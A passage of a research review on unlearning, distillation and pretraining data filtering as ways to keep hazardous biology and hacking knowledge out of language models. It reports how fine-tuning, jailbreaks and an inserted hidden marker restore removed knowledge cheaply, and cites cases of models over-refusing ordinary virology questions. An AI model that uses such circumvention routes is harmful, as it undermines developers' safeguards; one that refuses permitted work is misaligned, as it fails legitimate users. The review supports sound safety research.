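Removed knowledge can also return without an attacker. According to *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), existing unlearning methods fail when someone compresses the model to 4 bits per weight, which people often do to run it on cheaper hardware.

### Copying only the outputs

A more promising approach combines unlearning with *distillation*, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first showed that a model can keep a capability its outputs no longer show. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and a second on English alone. They fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs were almost indistinguishable from those of the English-only model, even on Korean text. When they retrained both on Korean, the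 bilingual model recovered the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A student trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs was about as slow to learn Korean as the English-only model.

The starting weights made the difference. A fine-tuned model can keep knowledge that its outputs no longer show, but a fresh student receives only the outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore unlearn first and then distil the result into a new model. To save computing power, they can also start the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

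starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise.

In this formula, α sets the amount of damage, from none at 0 to complete replacement at 1, and β scales the noise. More damage makes the knowledge harder to recover but takes more training to repair. At the strongest setting in the language and arithmetic experiments, the resulting model matched one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. The method used 60–80% as much computing power as training from scratch and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

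The evidence that distillation removes hazardous knowledge is weaker. Distillation slowed relearning on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, but general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues attribute this to insufficient training, since they distilled on text equal to 0.015% of the model's original training data. A developer with more resources might do better, but the WMDP experiments don't show that.

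Distillation helps only if the teacher model's outputs lack the knowledge, and its benefits depend on how the student model is initialised. *DUET* (2026) trains a student to imitate a model prompted to withhold facts about Harry Potter. The prompt alone cut the model's score on those facts from about 40 to 4.5, but an adversarial prompt raised it back to 37.6. The distilled model's score stayed low. This shows that the distilled model resists prompts, which is a much easier test than resisting retraining.

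Some researchers try to make a model hard to retrain on forbidden subjects. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pushes some of the model's internal signals into a range where further training on such a subject has little effect. On the WMDP benchmark, the method resisted retraining better than ordinary unlearning did. Such results need testing by determined attackers, because Deeb and Roger defeated an earlier defence against fine-tuning by trying a wider range of training settings.

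### What removal leaves open

Even perfect removal might not prevent harmful outputs. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that removal is often "neither necessary nor sufficient" to control what a model produces. It is often unnecessary because a developer can block unwanted outputs without changing the weights. It is insufficient because models can produce content that was not in their training data. A model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spider-Man might still draw something very like him. A user can also supply the removed information in a prompt for the model to reason from.

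Cooper and colleagues add that what should be removed is often not well defined. A developer can retrain a model without a particular paper on designing flu viruses, but no set of documents exactly contains a general concept like "how to synthesize a toxic molecule."

The claim that removal is unnecessary assumes that someone controls the model's outputs, which is false for an open-weight model. The risk that users will supply the missing information in a prompt is less worrying when the user is a novice, because they would first have to find the right paper and recognise that it matters, which may be the hard part. The risk that a model will infer what was removed is a stronger objection, and it gets stronger as models get better at reasoning.

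Barez and colleagues warn that, with dual-use knowledge, a model could also use inference to rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless pieces. They add that a model without one route to a dangerous chemical may suggest another that starts from different materials. Removing the ordinary chemistry behind both routes would make the model much less useful to honest chemists. Barez and colleagues also warn that unlearning can interfere with a model's other safeguards. They consider privacy the most workable use of unlearning, because the developer can identify the records to remove.

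This objection applies more to skills than to isolated facts. A model can't work out an arbitrary date from general knowledge, and some experimental results may be almost as hard to derive. Unlearning is therefore probably most useful where a dangerous task depends on details that someone could discover only in a laboratory.

### The case for deletion

Defenders of unlearning can reply that every other safeguard has to work each time the model is used. Refusal training fails if the model answers one request it should have declined, a filter fails if it misses one harmful output, and an access check fails if it admits one impostor. If a model refuses 99.9% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Li and colleagues argue that an unlearned model is safer because even a successful *jailbreak*, a prompt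 that defeats the model's safeguards, cannot extract knowledge the model no longer has.

The argument is sound for knowledge that has actually been removed, but it doesn't cover RMU. Deeb and Roger cite later work that used handwritten jailbreaks to recover hazardous information from a model that had undergone RMU. When knowledge is only hidden, safety still depends on the hiding working every time.

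Imperfect unlearning may still be worthwhile for a closed model, because outsiders cannot freely retrain its weights. If customers can fine-tune the model through an online service, the developer can apply unlearning again before deploying each customised version. Deeb and Roger accept that making information sufficiently hard to reach could be enough for safety, but say that developers tend to overestimate how hard they have made it.

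An open-weight model needs removal that survives retraining, and for now the likeliest methods are distillation and filtering the data before training. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Lee, Foote and colleagues point out that these developers could make the large model unlearn hazardous knowledge before distilling it, at little extra expense.

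## What is gained by never teaching a model the dangerous material?

Pretraining data filtering avoids the main weakness of unlearning, because the weights of a well-filtered model should contain no hidden knowledge to recover. An attacker has to teach the model the missing material, which takes more data and computing power than recovering hidden knowledge, though the amount needed is sometimes surprisingly small.

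The developer has to plan the filtering early, because if the filter misses an important set of papers, the developer can remove their contents from the model only by retraining it or falling back on unlearning.

### From keywords to single words

A pretraining dataset contains at least hundreds of millions of documents, so experts can't read them all, and checking each one with a large model would take a lot of compute. The usual solution is to run a fast test on every document and a slower one only on doubtful cases. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter of this kind for biology. They used a language model to list key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set, then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the training documents passed this screen and went into the training data without a second test.

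A keyword search also flags harmless documents, such as articles about washing salad that contain the word "pathogen". O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on 198,184 labelled examples. The classifier is a small model that estimates how likely a document is to contain hazardous material. It reads only the documents that the keyword search flags, and the developer discards any that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more hazardous documents but also discards more harmless ones. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the language model.

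Otherwise harmless documents can contain dangerous passages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that the early language model GPT-2 learned basic French from English web pages that quoted a few French phrases. A filter for French that works on whole documents would have to either keep those pages or discard a lot of good English.

Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead. Imagine a travel article with one sentence about treating altitude sickness, and a developer who wants a model that knows no medicine. In ordinary training, the model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. With *loss masking*, the developer minimises

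loss = −Σ mₜ × log p(token t | earlier tokens),

where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, and mₜ is 0 for tokens about medicine and 1 for all others. The model still reads the sentence about altitude sickness, which helps it make sense of the rest of the article, but it gets no training in predicting that sentence. A stricter version, *removal*, also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never sees it.

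Someone has to label the tokens, and the right label depends on context, because "virus" may refer to a disease or to malicious software. Rathi and Radford got their first labels from a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features with recognisable meanings, about 600 of which concerned medicine. They used those labels to train a classifier that needs much less compute and reads the text in both directions.

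### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For another, they discarded every document the keyword search flagged, which was 8.4% of the main dataset and 9.4% of the more specialised text used in the last phase of training. A weaker filter kept flagged documents in that last phase if the classifier labelled them harmless, which reduced the share discarded there to 5.0%.

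A model could score 46% on WMDP's biology questions just by choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. They also ran a version that hid the options and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but not as low as models treated with *circuit breaking*, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it reads hazardous text. Filtering caused no noticeable loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

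O'Brien and colleagues found the advantage of filtering when they attacked the models by fine-tuning each one on WMDP's biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps, a total of 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining.

The contrast was even clearer when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless text, in this case ordinary Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not rise. Companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, so they could remove a safeguard without meaning to.

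Filtering did not stop a model from using hazardous facts that someone put in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given each question with its abstract. Circuit breaking did stop models from using the abstracts this way, and a model with both protections withstood a wider range of attacks than a model with only one. But no combination worked against an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the abstract.

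How much this weakness matters depends on whether the attacker can understand the dangerous material without help. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper with a search tool could simply read it, so the model may add little. The model could help more if the attacker can't understand the paper, because explaining difficult papers is one of the things language models do best.

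O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping this would protect them better than ignorance. They had another model rewrite the forget set with errors and mixed the result into the last phase of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions. They suspect that even false text about biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

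### Larger models lose more

Rathi and Radford studied how the effect of filtering training data changes with model size. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous material because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show dangerous abilities. They removed medicine from the training data and tried to preserve neighbouring subjects such as biology.

The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth as much computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth as much. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models. In multiple-choice tests based on medical exams, the largest filtered models scored close to chance. When asked open questions, they sometimes produced fluent nonsense, such as "Bone cysts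 are a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology but did not affect their knowledge of subjects further from medicine.

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. At the largest size, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much text as the one treated with the unlearning method RMU. The model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as much, and the one trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much.

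The result for document filtering is much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. One possible reason is that O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed more than they needed to, while Rathi and Radford chose a threshold that balanced missed documents against false alarms. Medicine is also a much broader subject than hazardous virology and appears in more kinds of text, so a filter has more chances to miss something. The unlearning methods that filtering was compared against also differed between the two experiments.

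### Models of viral proteins

Specialised biology models learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by filling in amino acids that its developer has hidden. Biologists can use such a model to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. These predictions could help someone design a vaccine or make a virus more dangerous.

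According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, only 1.4% of biology models other than language models have any safeguards, compared with 95% of the most advanced language models. Developers who have added safeguards have often filtered the training data. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The AI Security Institute notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason why releasing their models' weights is acceptable.

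Filtering made ESM3 much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and only slightly worse for other proteins. It is less clear how long the protection lasts. A group including Scale AI and Princeton University reported that harmful knowledge may persist in Evo 2's hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it. Other researchers improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on the genomes left out of its training data. But they had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they couldn't tell how much of the loss they had reversed.

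Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained versions of the same protein language models on filtered and unfiltered data (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026). The AI Security Institute helped lead the study. The models came in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. The widest filter removed every viral protein and its close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the data.

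Filtering made models of every size worse at filling in hidden amino acids in viral proteins, but hardly changed their performance on other proteins. The models also ranked mutations by their predicted effects, and were scored on how well their rankings matched laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Increasing the size of the unfiltered model from 8 million to 3 billion weights raised its score on viral proteins by 0.196. With a filter that removed all viral proteins, the same increase in size added only 0.071. On non-viral proteins, both models gained about 0.23.

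However, most of the damage concerned retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the unfiltered models performed best. A filter can't remove much ability where the model would have had little anyway. On the family that includes influenza, the largest model's score for mutations fell by only 0.018.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they could fill in amino acids as well as the unfiltered ones. The table shows roughly what this would cost if an H100, a powerful AI chip, rents for $4 an hour. It covers viruses that infect bacteria and unclassified viruses, which took the most computing power to restore.

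| Number of weights | Cost of recovery |
|---|---|
| 35 million or fewer | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 |

Performance on some of the more worrying viruses was cheaper to restore. In the model with 650 million weights, performance on influenza A and a group of other human-infecting viruses had recovered by the first check, after about $2 of computing. The fine-tuning slightly worsened performance on non-viral proteins, but by much less than it improved performance on viral ones.

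### Hard to undo and cheap to undo

Researchers call filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard available for open-weight models, yet Maiwald and colleagues reversed it for very little money. Both claims can be true because tamper resistance is relative. O'Brien and colleagues' attack took 10,000 steps, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full run of it would cost about $50. Attackers can usually defeat older safeguards in a few hundred steps, and 300 steps would cost $1.50 at the same rate. Filtering is a large improvement in relative terms, but a $50 cost would not stop anyone who was seriously trying to build a weapon.

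Restoring knowledge also takes far less training than acquiring it from scratch. The 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' attack were about 0.06% of the text used to train each model. A filtered model can already read scientific prose and has learned a good deal of general biology, so the attacker only has to add one subject.

Missing knowledge may be harder to restore in larger models. In the protein study, the cost of restoring it rose at least threefold between the two largest sizes, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much bigger models. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one kind of model and one training run per size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to the computing power spent on their original training, so an attacker's costs may not grow as fast as the developer's.

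These prices cover only computing. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with a ready-made collection of relevant papers, which had also supplied the keywords for their filter. A real attacker would have to assemble one, which takes some knowledge of virology. Sequence data is easier to get, since most known viral proteins are in public databases.

Controlling access to data could therefore make filtering much stronger. In the protein study's model with 650 million weights, removing some virus families from the training data had little effect on performance on the others. This suggests that the model could not easily learn about one family from data on others. If governments restricted access to the most dangerous new data, as some researchers have proposed, an attacker might have nothing to fine-tune on.

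The barrier would still be incomplete. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. This closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model in predicting viral mutations on one set of tests and 33% on another. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

Skill is another barrier, since many people who might want to misuse a model don't know how to fine-tune one, but AI may be lowering this barrier. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether coding agents can recreate biology models from limited public information, a harder task than fine-tuning a finished model. The Institute expects agents to get better at it.

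### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models, and said it had filtered material about cyberattacks out of the training data. Moonshot measured the effect with a test described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). The model receives a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and must exploit the flaw to run code of its choice. A version trained without the filter succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model on 81.0%.

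The filter doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the model can still usually break into flawed software.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of an earlier model, Kimi K3. According to Maier, the company removed security material from two later stages: a middle phase of training and the practice tasks the model learned from by trial and error. The new model presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking during its original pretraining.

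General programming skill probably explains more. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3% of the same tasks. The unfiltered version of the new model scored 57.2 percentage points higher than K3 and the filtered version 47.7 points higher, so about five-sixths of the improvement happened without the security material. Finding a flaw means reading code closely and working out what it does in unusual conditions, and Moonshot deliberately kept the coding tasks that teach this. The test also supplies the code and a hint, much as O'Brien and colleagues gave their models the relevant abstract.

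Filtering, like unlearning, therefore seems to work better on isolated facts than on skills that a model can assemble from harmless parts.

Moonshot's goal was also modest. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard the filter may have been enough. Moonshot measured a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek at 85.7% on the same test, and the filter kept K3.1 Pro from beating that score. An attacker who could already download DeepSeek's model gained little from Moonshot's, at least on this kind of task. But a standard based on what others have released offers less protection each time someone releases a stronger model.

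### What honest users lose

Claims that filtering has no side effects depend on which subjects the researchers test. O'Brien and colleagues tested harmless biology with school and college questions, leaving out virology and medical genetics because these overlap too much with the hazardous questions. This is a sensible way to check for accidental damage, but it provides little evidence of how well a filtered model would serve the users most likely to notice the loss, such as a virology student or a vaccine designer asking about surface proteins.

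A narrower filter removes less useful material but may leave more of the danger. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. The model kept its useful abilities, and its margin above random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33%. For example, if guessing scores 25% and the original model scored 55%, the filtered model would score 45%.

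For proteins, a narrow filter worked relatively well. In the model with 650 million weights, Maiwald and colleagues compared removing every viral protein and its relatives with removing only those from viruses that infect humans. The wider filter discarded 42 times as much data but was only about 1.6 times as effective at worsening predictions for viral proteins. Much of the extra data came from viruses that infect other organisms, including bacteria. Researchers study the viruses that infect bacteria as possible treatments for infections that antibiotics can't cure, so a developer who wants to limit the harm to medical research has good reason to choose the narrow filter.

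Honest users can also undo the filter. A vaccine laboratory that has viral sequences and a competent programmer can restore a protein model for the same $80 as an attacker, and a virologist can paste a paper into the conversation. For a closed model, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer could give trusted users access to a database of the missing material. Because the filter is cheap to reverse, it is weak against skilled attackers, but it also burdens skilled researchers less. In practice, filtering separates people by their data and expertise, regardless of their intentions. This is useful if the main worry is a novice who wants a weapon, since most novices lack both the data and the expertise.

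The burden falls more heavily on honest novices, such as students, doctors in small hospitals and researchers moving into a new field. They may not know which paper to give the model, and a model that has never encountered an idea can't suggest it. Defenders in computer security also lose out. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations find flaws in their own software, especially old systems that nobody has checked for years. But showing that a flaw is serious often means exploiting it, and exploitation is the skill Moonshot tried to reduce.

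## Must a model understand dangerous material in order to refuse it?

Filtering and unlearning both rest on the assumption that a model is safer the less it knows about a dangerous subject. Some researchers think this can backfire, because a model may not recognise dangerous material if it has never seen any. Suppose a developer removes all virology from an assistant's training data and then trains the assistant to refuse dangerous requests. The assistant may not distinguish a question about choosing a vaccine target from one about helping a virus evade antibodies, so it might refuse both or try to answer both. Its answers would usually be harmless because it knows so little virology, but O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use a hazardous paper that someone pastes into the conversation.

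### Training on toxic text

Much of the evidence for this claim concerns abusive language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They gave every version the same amount of clean web text, then added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum that they treated as almost completely toxic, so that it made up between 0 and 25% of the training data.

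Their reasoning starts from how a neural network represents concepts. It often represents a concept as a direction in its internal lists of numbers, but it has more concepts to represent than there are numbers in a list, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues define

entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other concept j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. The result is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. If toxicity and medicine overlapped by 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity would also push it 0.8 units away from medicine. In a tiny model that had to fit 12 patterns into lists of four numbers, a rare pattern was more entangled than the common ones, and adding examples of it reduced the overlap. Li and colleagues therefore expected that a model with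 more experience of toxic text would be easier to make polite without other damage.

They tested this by *steering*, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the toxic direction as it writes. The table compares the model trained only on clean text with the one trained on 10% toxic text. The two toxicity scores come from different sets of prompts and run from 0 to 100. The last column measures errors in predicting ordinary text. Lower is better in every column.

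| Training data and steering | Toxicity (Toxigen) | Toxicity (Real Toxicity Prompts) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% toxic, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Toxic training data made the unsteered model worse, but weak steering made it much less toxic than the clean model at almost the same prediction error. The results for stronger steering are less clear, because it damaged the model trained on toxic text more than the clean one. On Real Toxicity Prompts, medium steering of the model trained on toxic text gave a toxicity of 14.3 and an error of 2.85, about the same as strong steering of the clean model.

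The benefit also depended on the method. Training on pairs of better and worse answers brought the Toxigen score down to 27.5 for the model with toxic data and 38.9 for the clean one, but ordinary fine-tuning on good examples left the two models only 1.7 points apart. In an automated jailbreak test with 200 harmful prompts, strong steering reduced the attack's success rate to 38.5% for the model with toxic data and 46% for the clean one, a gap that chance might explain. More toxic text did not always help. Steering worked best when toxic text made up about 10% of the data, and Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the right share for their own models by experiment.

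### Learning to read without learning to write

Li and colleagues' models had to learn to write toxic text before the researchers could suppress it. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SLUNG that is meant to avoid this. A classifier first labels the risky parts of the training text. The *masked* version then applies essentially the same loss masking that Rathi and Radford used to keep a model ignorant of medicine, but with nearly the opposite aim. To predict the harmless words that follow an insult, the model has to understand the insult to some extent. The *unlikelihood* version also penalises the model for predicting the insult. The penalty for giving a risky token a probability of p is −log(1 − p), which is 2.3 when p is 90% and 0.1 when p is 10%.

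Wang and colleagues repeated the last stretch of Olmo-1B's pretraining, about 4 billion tokens, and replaced some of the documents with 212 million tokens from Reddit posts that had failed a toxicity filter. To measure understanding, they trained a simple classifier to detect toxic comments from the model's internal activity. Toxic comments were easier to detect in models trained with either version of SLUNG than in models trained normally on the same posts, and the SLUNG models wrote significantly less toxic text. Adding only the harmless sentences from Reddit did not improve detection, which suggests that the improvement came from the toxic sentences.

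A second experiment used question-and-answer profiles of invented authors. The researchers treated the authors' names as risky and everything else as ordinary. After normal training, the model named an author in 34.3% of its answers and got 28.2% of them fully correct. With the masked version, these figures fell to 4.1% and 20.8%. When asked how critics had received one author's books, the model replied that they had praised "his meticulous research", without naming the author.

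This is less reassuring for hazardous knowledge than for copyrighted names. The model learned the facts around the forbidden words, but the developer of a virology assistant wants to withhold the facts themselves. A model that understands a dangerous procedure well enough to talk around it could reveal it in other words. Wang and colleagues also measured how easily a classifier could detect toxicity, not whether the model refuses a harmful request.

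### Marking hazardous sentences

Lee and colleagues apply the idea to biology and do test refusal. Their method, *Token Inoculation*, teaches a model hazardous answers but ties them to a marker that users never see:

1. A program scores each sentence in a collection of hazardous biology papers. The score is high if the wording resembles sentences about laboratory manipulation, with words like "plasmid", and low if it resembles sentences about patients and outbreaks. The program puts the marker before every sentence above a threshold, which is about 40% of them.
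2. The developer continues the model's pretraining on these papers, mixed with Wikipedia articles. The marker itself is left out of the loss, so the model learns what kind of text follows it but not to write it.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on 2,000 hazardous questions, with the marker placed just before each answer. The same training includes 500 of these questions without the marker, each paired with a refusal, and about 7,000 ordinary questions and conversations.
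4. When the public uses the model, the developer leaves the marker out, so the model refuses.

The scoring is crude. In one paper on Epstein–Barr virus, the program marked a sentence that only lists the immune cells controlling the infection.

Lee and colleagues tested Token Inoculation on several models, chiefly Qwen2.5-14B. That model's accuracy on WMDP's hazardous biology questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing because refusals count as wrong. Its general accuracy, an average over biology, virology and subjects outside science, fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Refusal training alone cut accuracy on the hazardous questions to 1.9%, but it also cut general accuracy to 47.9%. The unlearning method RMU came close to Token Inoculation on both measures, with 22.9% and 72.7%.

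The comparison with refusal training is less reliable than these averages suggest, because refusal training's results varied widely between runs. On the paper's combined score for safety and usefulness, it averaged 0.42 in one set of experiments and 0.64 in another, against 0.83 for Token Inoculation. The general average also obscures losses in subjects close to the hazardous one. In a version of the model trained in a chat format, accuracy rose from 79.4% to 89.2% outside science but fell from 89.6% to 66.4% in biology.

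The difference from unlearning is clearer when the model has to write its own answers. Lee and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options and had other language models judge the responses. They counted a response as actionable if at least one of three judges found details, such as procedures or quantities, that could help someone produce a biological hazard.

| Method | Hazardous questions refused | Actionable responses to hazardous questions | Virology questions answered correctly | Virology questions refused |
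|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5% | 45.0% | 34.3% | 0% |
| Token Inoculation | 87.9% | 6.9% | 29.5% | 30.1% |
| Refusal training alone | 94.7% | 3.5% | 21.7% | 48.2% |
| RMU | 0.4% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 0% |

The model trained with RMU almost never refused. It answered 91.2% of the hazardous questions incorrectly, yet 13.8% of all its responses were actionable. On the 142 questions whose correct answers were themselves actionable, the actionable share rose to 38.7%, compared with 8.5% for Token Inoculation.

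Refusal training alone leaked the least, so Token Inoculation's advantage over it is that the model is more useful. But Token Inoculation still refused 30% of the ordinary virology questions, which a student or vaccine designer would notice often. They might prefer RMU's model, which refused none of these questions, but its answers were often wrong. These figures come from a single run of each method.

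Token Inoculation suits only closed models, because anyone who has the weights can insert the marker at the start of the model's answer and get the hazardous knowledge. All of that knowledge was still in the model, since the chat version scored 80.4% on the hazardous questions when the developer supplied the marker. Users gained nothing by typing the marker into a question, because the model had learned to respond to it only at the start of its own answer.

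### Does knowing more make refusal more precise?

Lee and colleagues make a stronger claim than that their method works. They argue that a model refuses more precisely the more it knows about the answers it must withhold. They measure precision as

refusal selectivity = 1 − (share of virology questions refused / share of hazardous questions refused).

This score is 1 if the model refuses only hazardous questions and 0 if it refuses hazardous and harmless questions equally often. In the open-ended test above, it was 0.66 for Token Inoculation and 0.49 for refusal training alone.

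To test the claim, the researchers varied the share of the 2,000 hazardous questions that had correct answers in the fine-tuning data, using five levels from 30% to 100%, and kept everything else the same. They did five runs at each level and excluded one, leaving 24. Models that scored higher on hazardous questions when given the marker also tended to be more selective without it. The rank correlation was 0.54, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

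This is decent evidence of a link, but weaker evidence of a cause than it looks. Lee and colleagues randomised the share of correct answers, but the correlation uses each model's final knowledge. Another difference between runs could have affected both knowledge and selectivity. In a smaller experiment with longer answers, selectivity had a correlation of 0.68 with final knowledge and 0.52 with the share of correct answers. The correlation with the share of correct answers is the fairer test. Lee and colleagues also excluded the one run because of its refusal rates, which are part of the outcome they were measuring.

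A bigger problem is that the models with less knowledge had been taught wrong answers. When only 30% of the answers were correct, the other 70% were false. These models had also all been trained on the hazardous papers during continued pretraining. The experiment therefore shows that training on correct answers makes refusal more selective than training on false ones, but it doesn't show how a model would behave if it had never been trained on the subject.

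### Refusing an unfamiliar subject

Rathi and Radford trained models that had barely encountered a subject, and found that some of them learned to refuse more easily. They fine-tuned their largest models, which have 1.8 billion weights, to give a one-sentence refusal to medical questions and a normal answer to everything else. They then tested the models on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal, which had seen blanks in place of medical words, refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more of the other questions. The model trained with loss masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one.

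The model trained with document filtering did badly, refusing general questions almost as often as medical ones. Lack of exposure to medical text can't fully explain this, because token removal filtered more thoroughly and gave the best result.

Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model can learn the simple rule of refusing when the words are unfamiliar. This rule would not work for toxicity, because abusive text consists largely of words the model has seen in harmless contexts. The rule might also explain why document filtering failed, since that method leaves medical words scattered through the remaining documents and so blurs the line between familiar and unfamiliar. The researchers did not test this explanation.

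The researchers did test whether a rule based on unfamiliarity could single out one part of a subject. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to distinguish papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease. Classifiers trained on the filtered models separated medicine from other subjects nearly as well as those trained on the unfiltered model, but did poorly at separating one branch of medicine from another. A developer could therefore teach a filtered model to refuse all of medicine, but would find it hard to make it refuse one branch and discuss the rest.

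The virology assistant needs the second kind of refusal because its developer wants it to help with vaccines. Rathi and Radford's result and Lee and colleagues' are compatible because a model may need to know very little to refuse a whole subject, but much more to refuse only the dangerous questions within it.

### Tendencies and knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues propose another way to reconcile the evidence. They distinguish knowledge, such as a scientific fact that appears in only a few training documents, from *propensities*, or tendencies, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests. Filtering can work for knowledge because a model is unlikely to guess a precise experimental result. But a model needs no special facts to be abusive, so filtering cannot remove that ability, and exposure to abusive text may help the model learn what to avoid.

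They tested half of this idea on two models with 1.7 billion weights each, one trained on ordinary data and one on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and it was much easier to defeat with prompts that contained several examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. This matches the hypothesis, although both models were small.

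The two models came from Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Safety Pretraining*, argues for rewriting harmful text instead of just deleting it. For example, they had a language model turn a web page about postcards of lynchings into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. They also turned harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and tagged harmful passages so that the finished model could steer away from them. The full recipe cut the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8% to 8.4% but modestly increased over-refusal.

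In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when a similar model began training on this rewritten material. Before any chat training, and with standard text generation, the model trained only on safe data was the least safe. The safest models started on the rewritten material 20% or 60% of the way through. But the model trained only on safe data had also missed the refusal dialogues, so a lack of refusal examples may explain its result better than a lack of understanding of harm.

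The experiments on toxic text by Li and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues also fit the hypothesis, as does the resistance of filtered models to relearning hazardous biology. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also supports the distinction between harmful tendencies and dangerous knowledge. In that study, deleting a specialised subset of a model's weights removed its ability to produce harmful responses, with little damage to its usefulness. Deleting the weights behind its answers to trivia questions also weakened its other abilities. If deleting hazardous facts would do similar damage, a developer can remove a bad tendency after training but has to keep dangerous knowledge out from the start.

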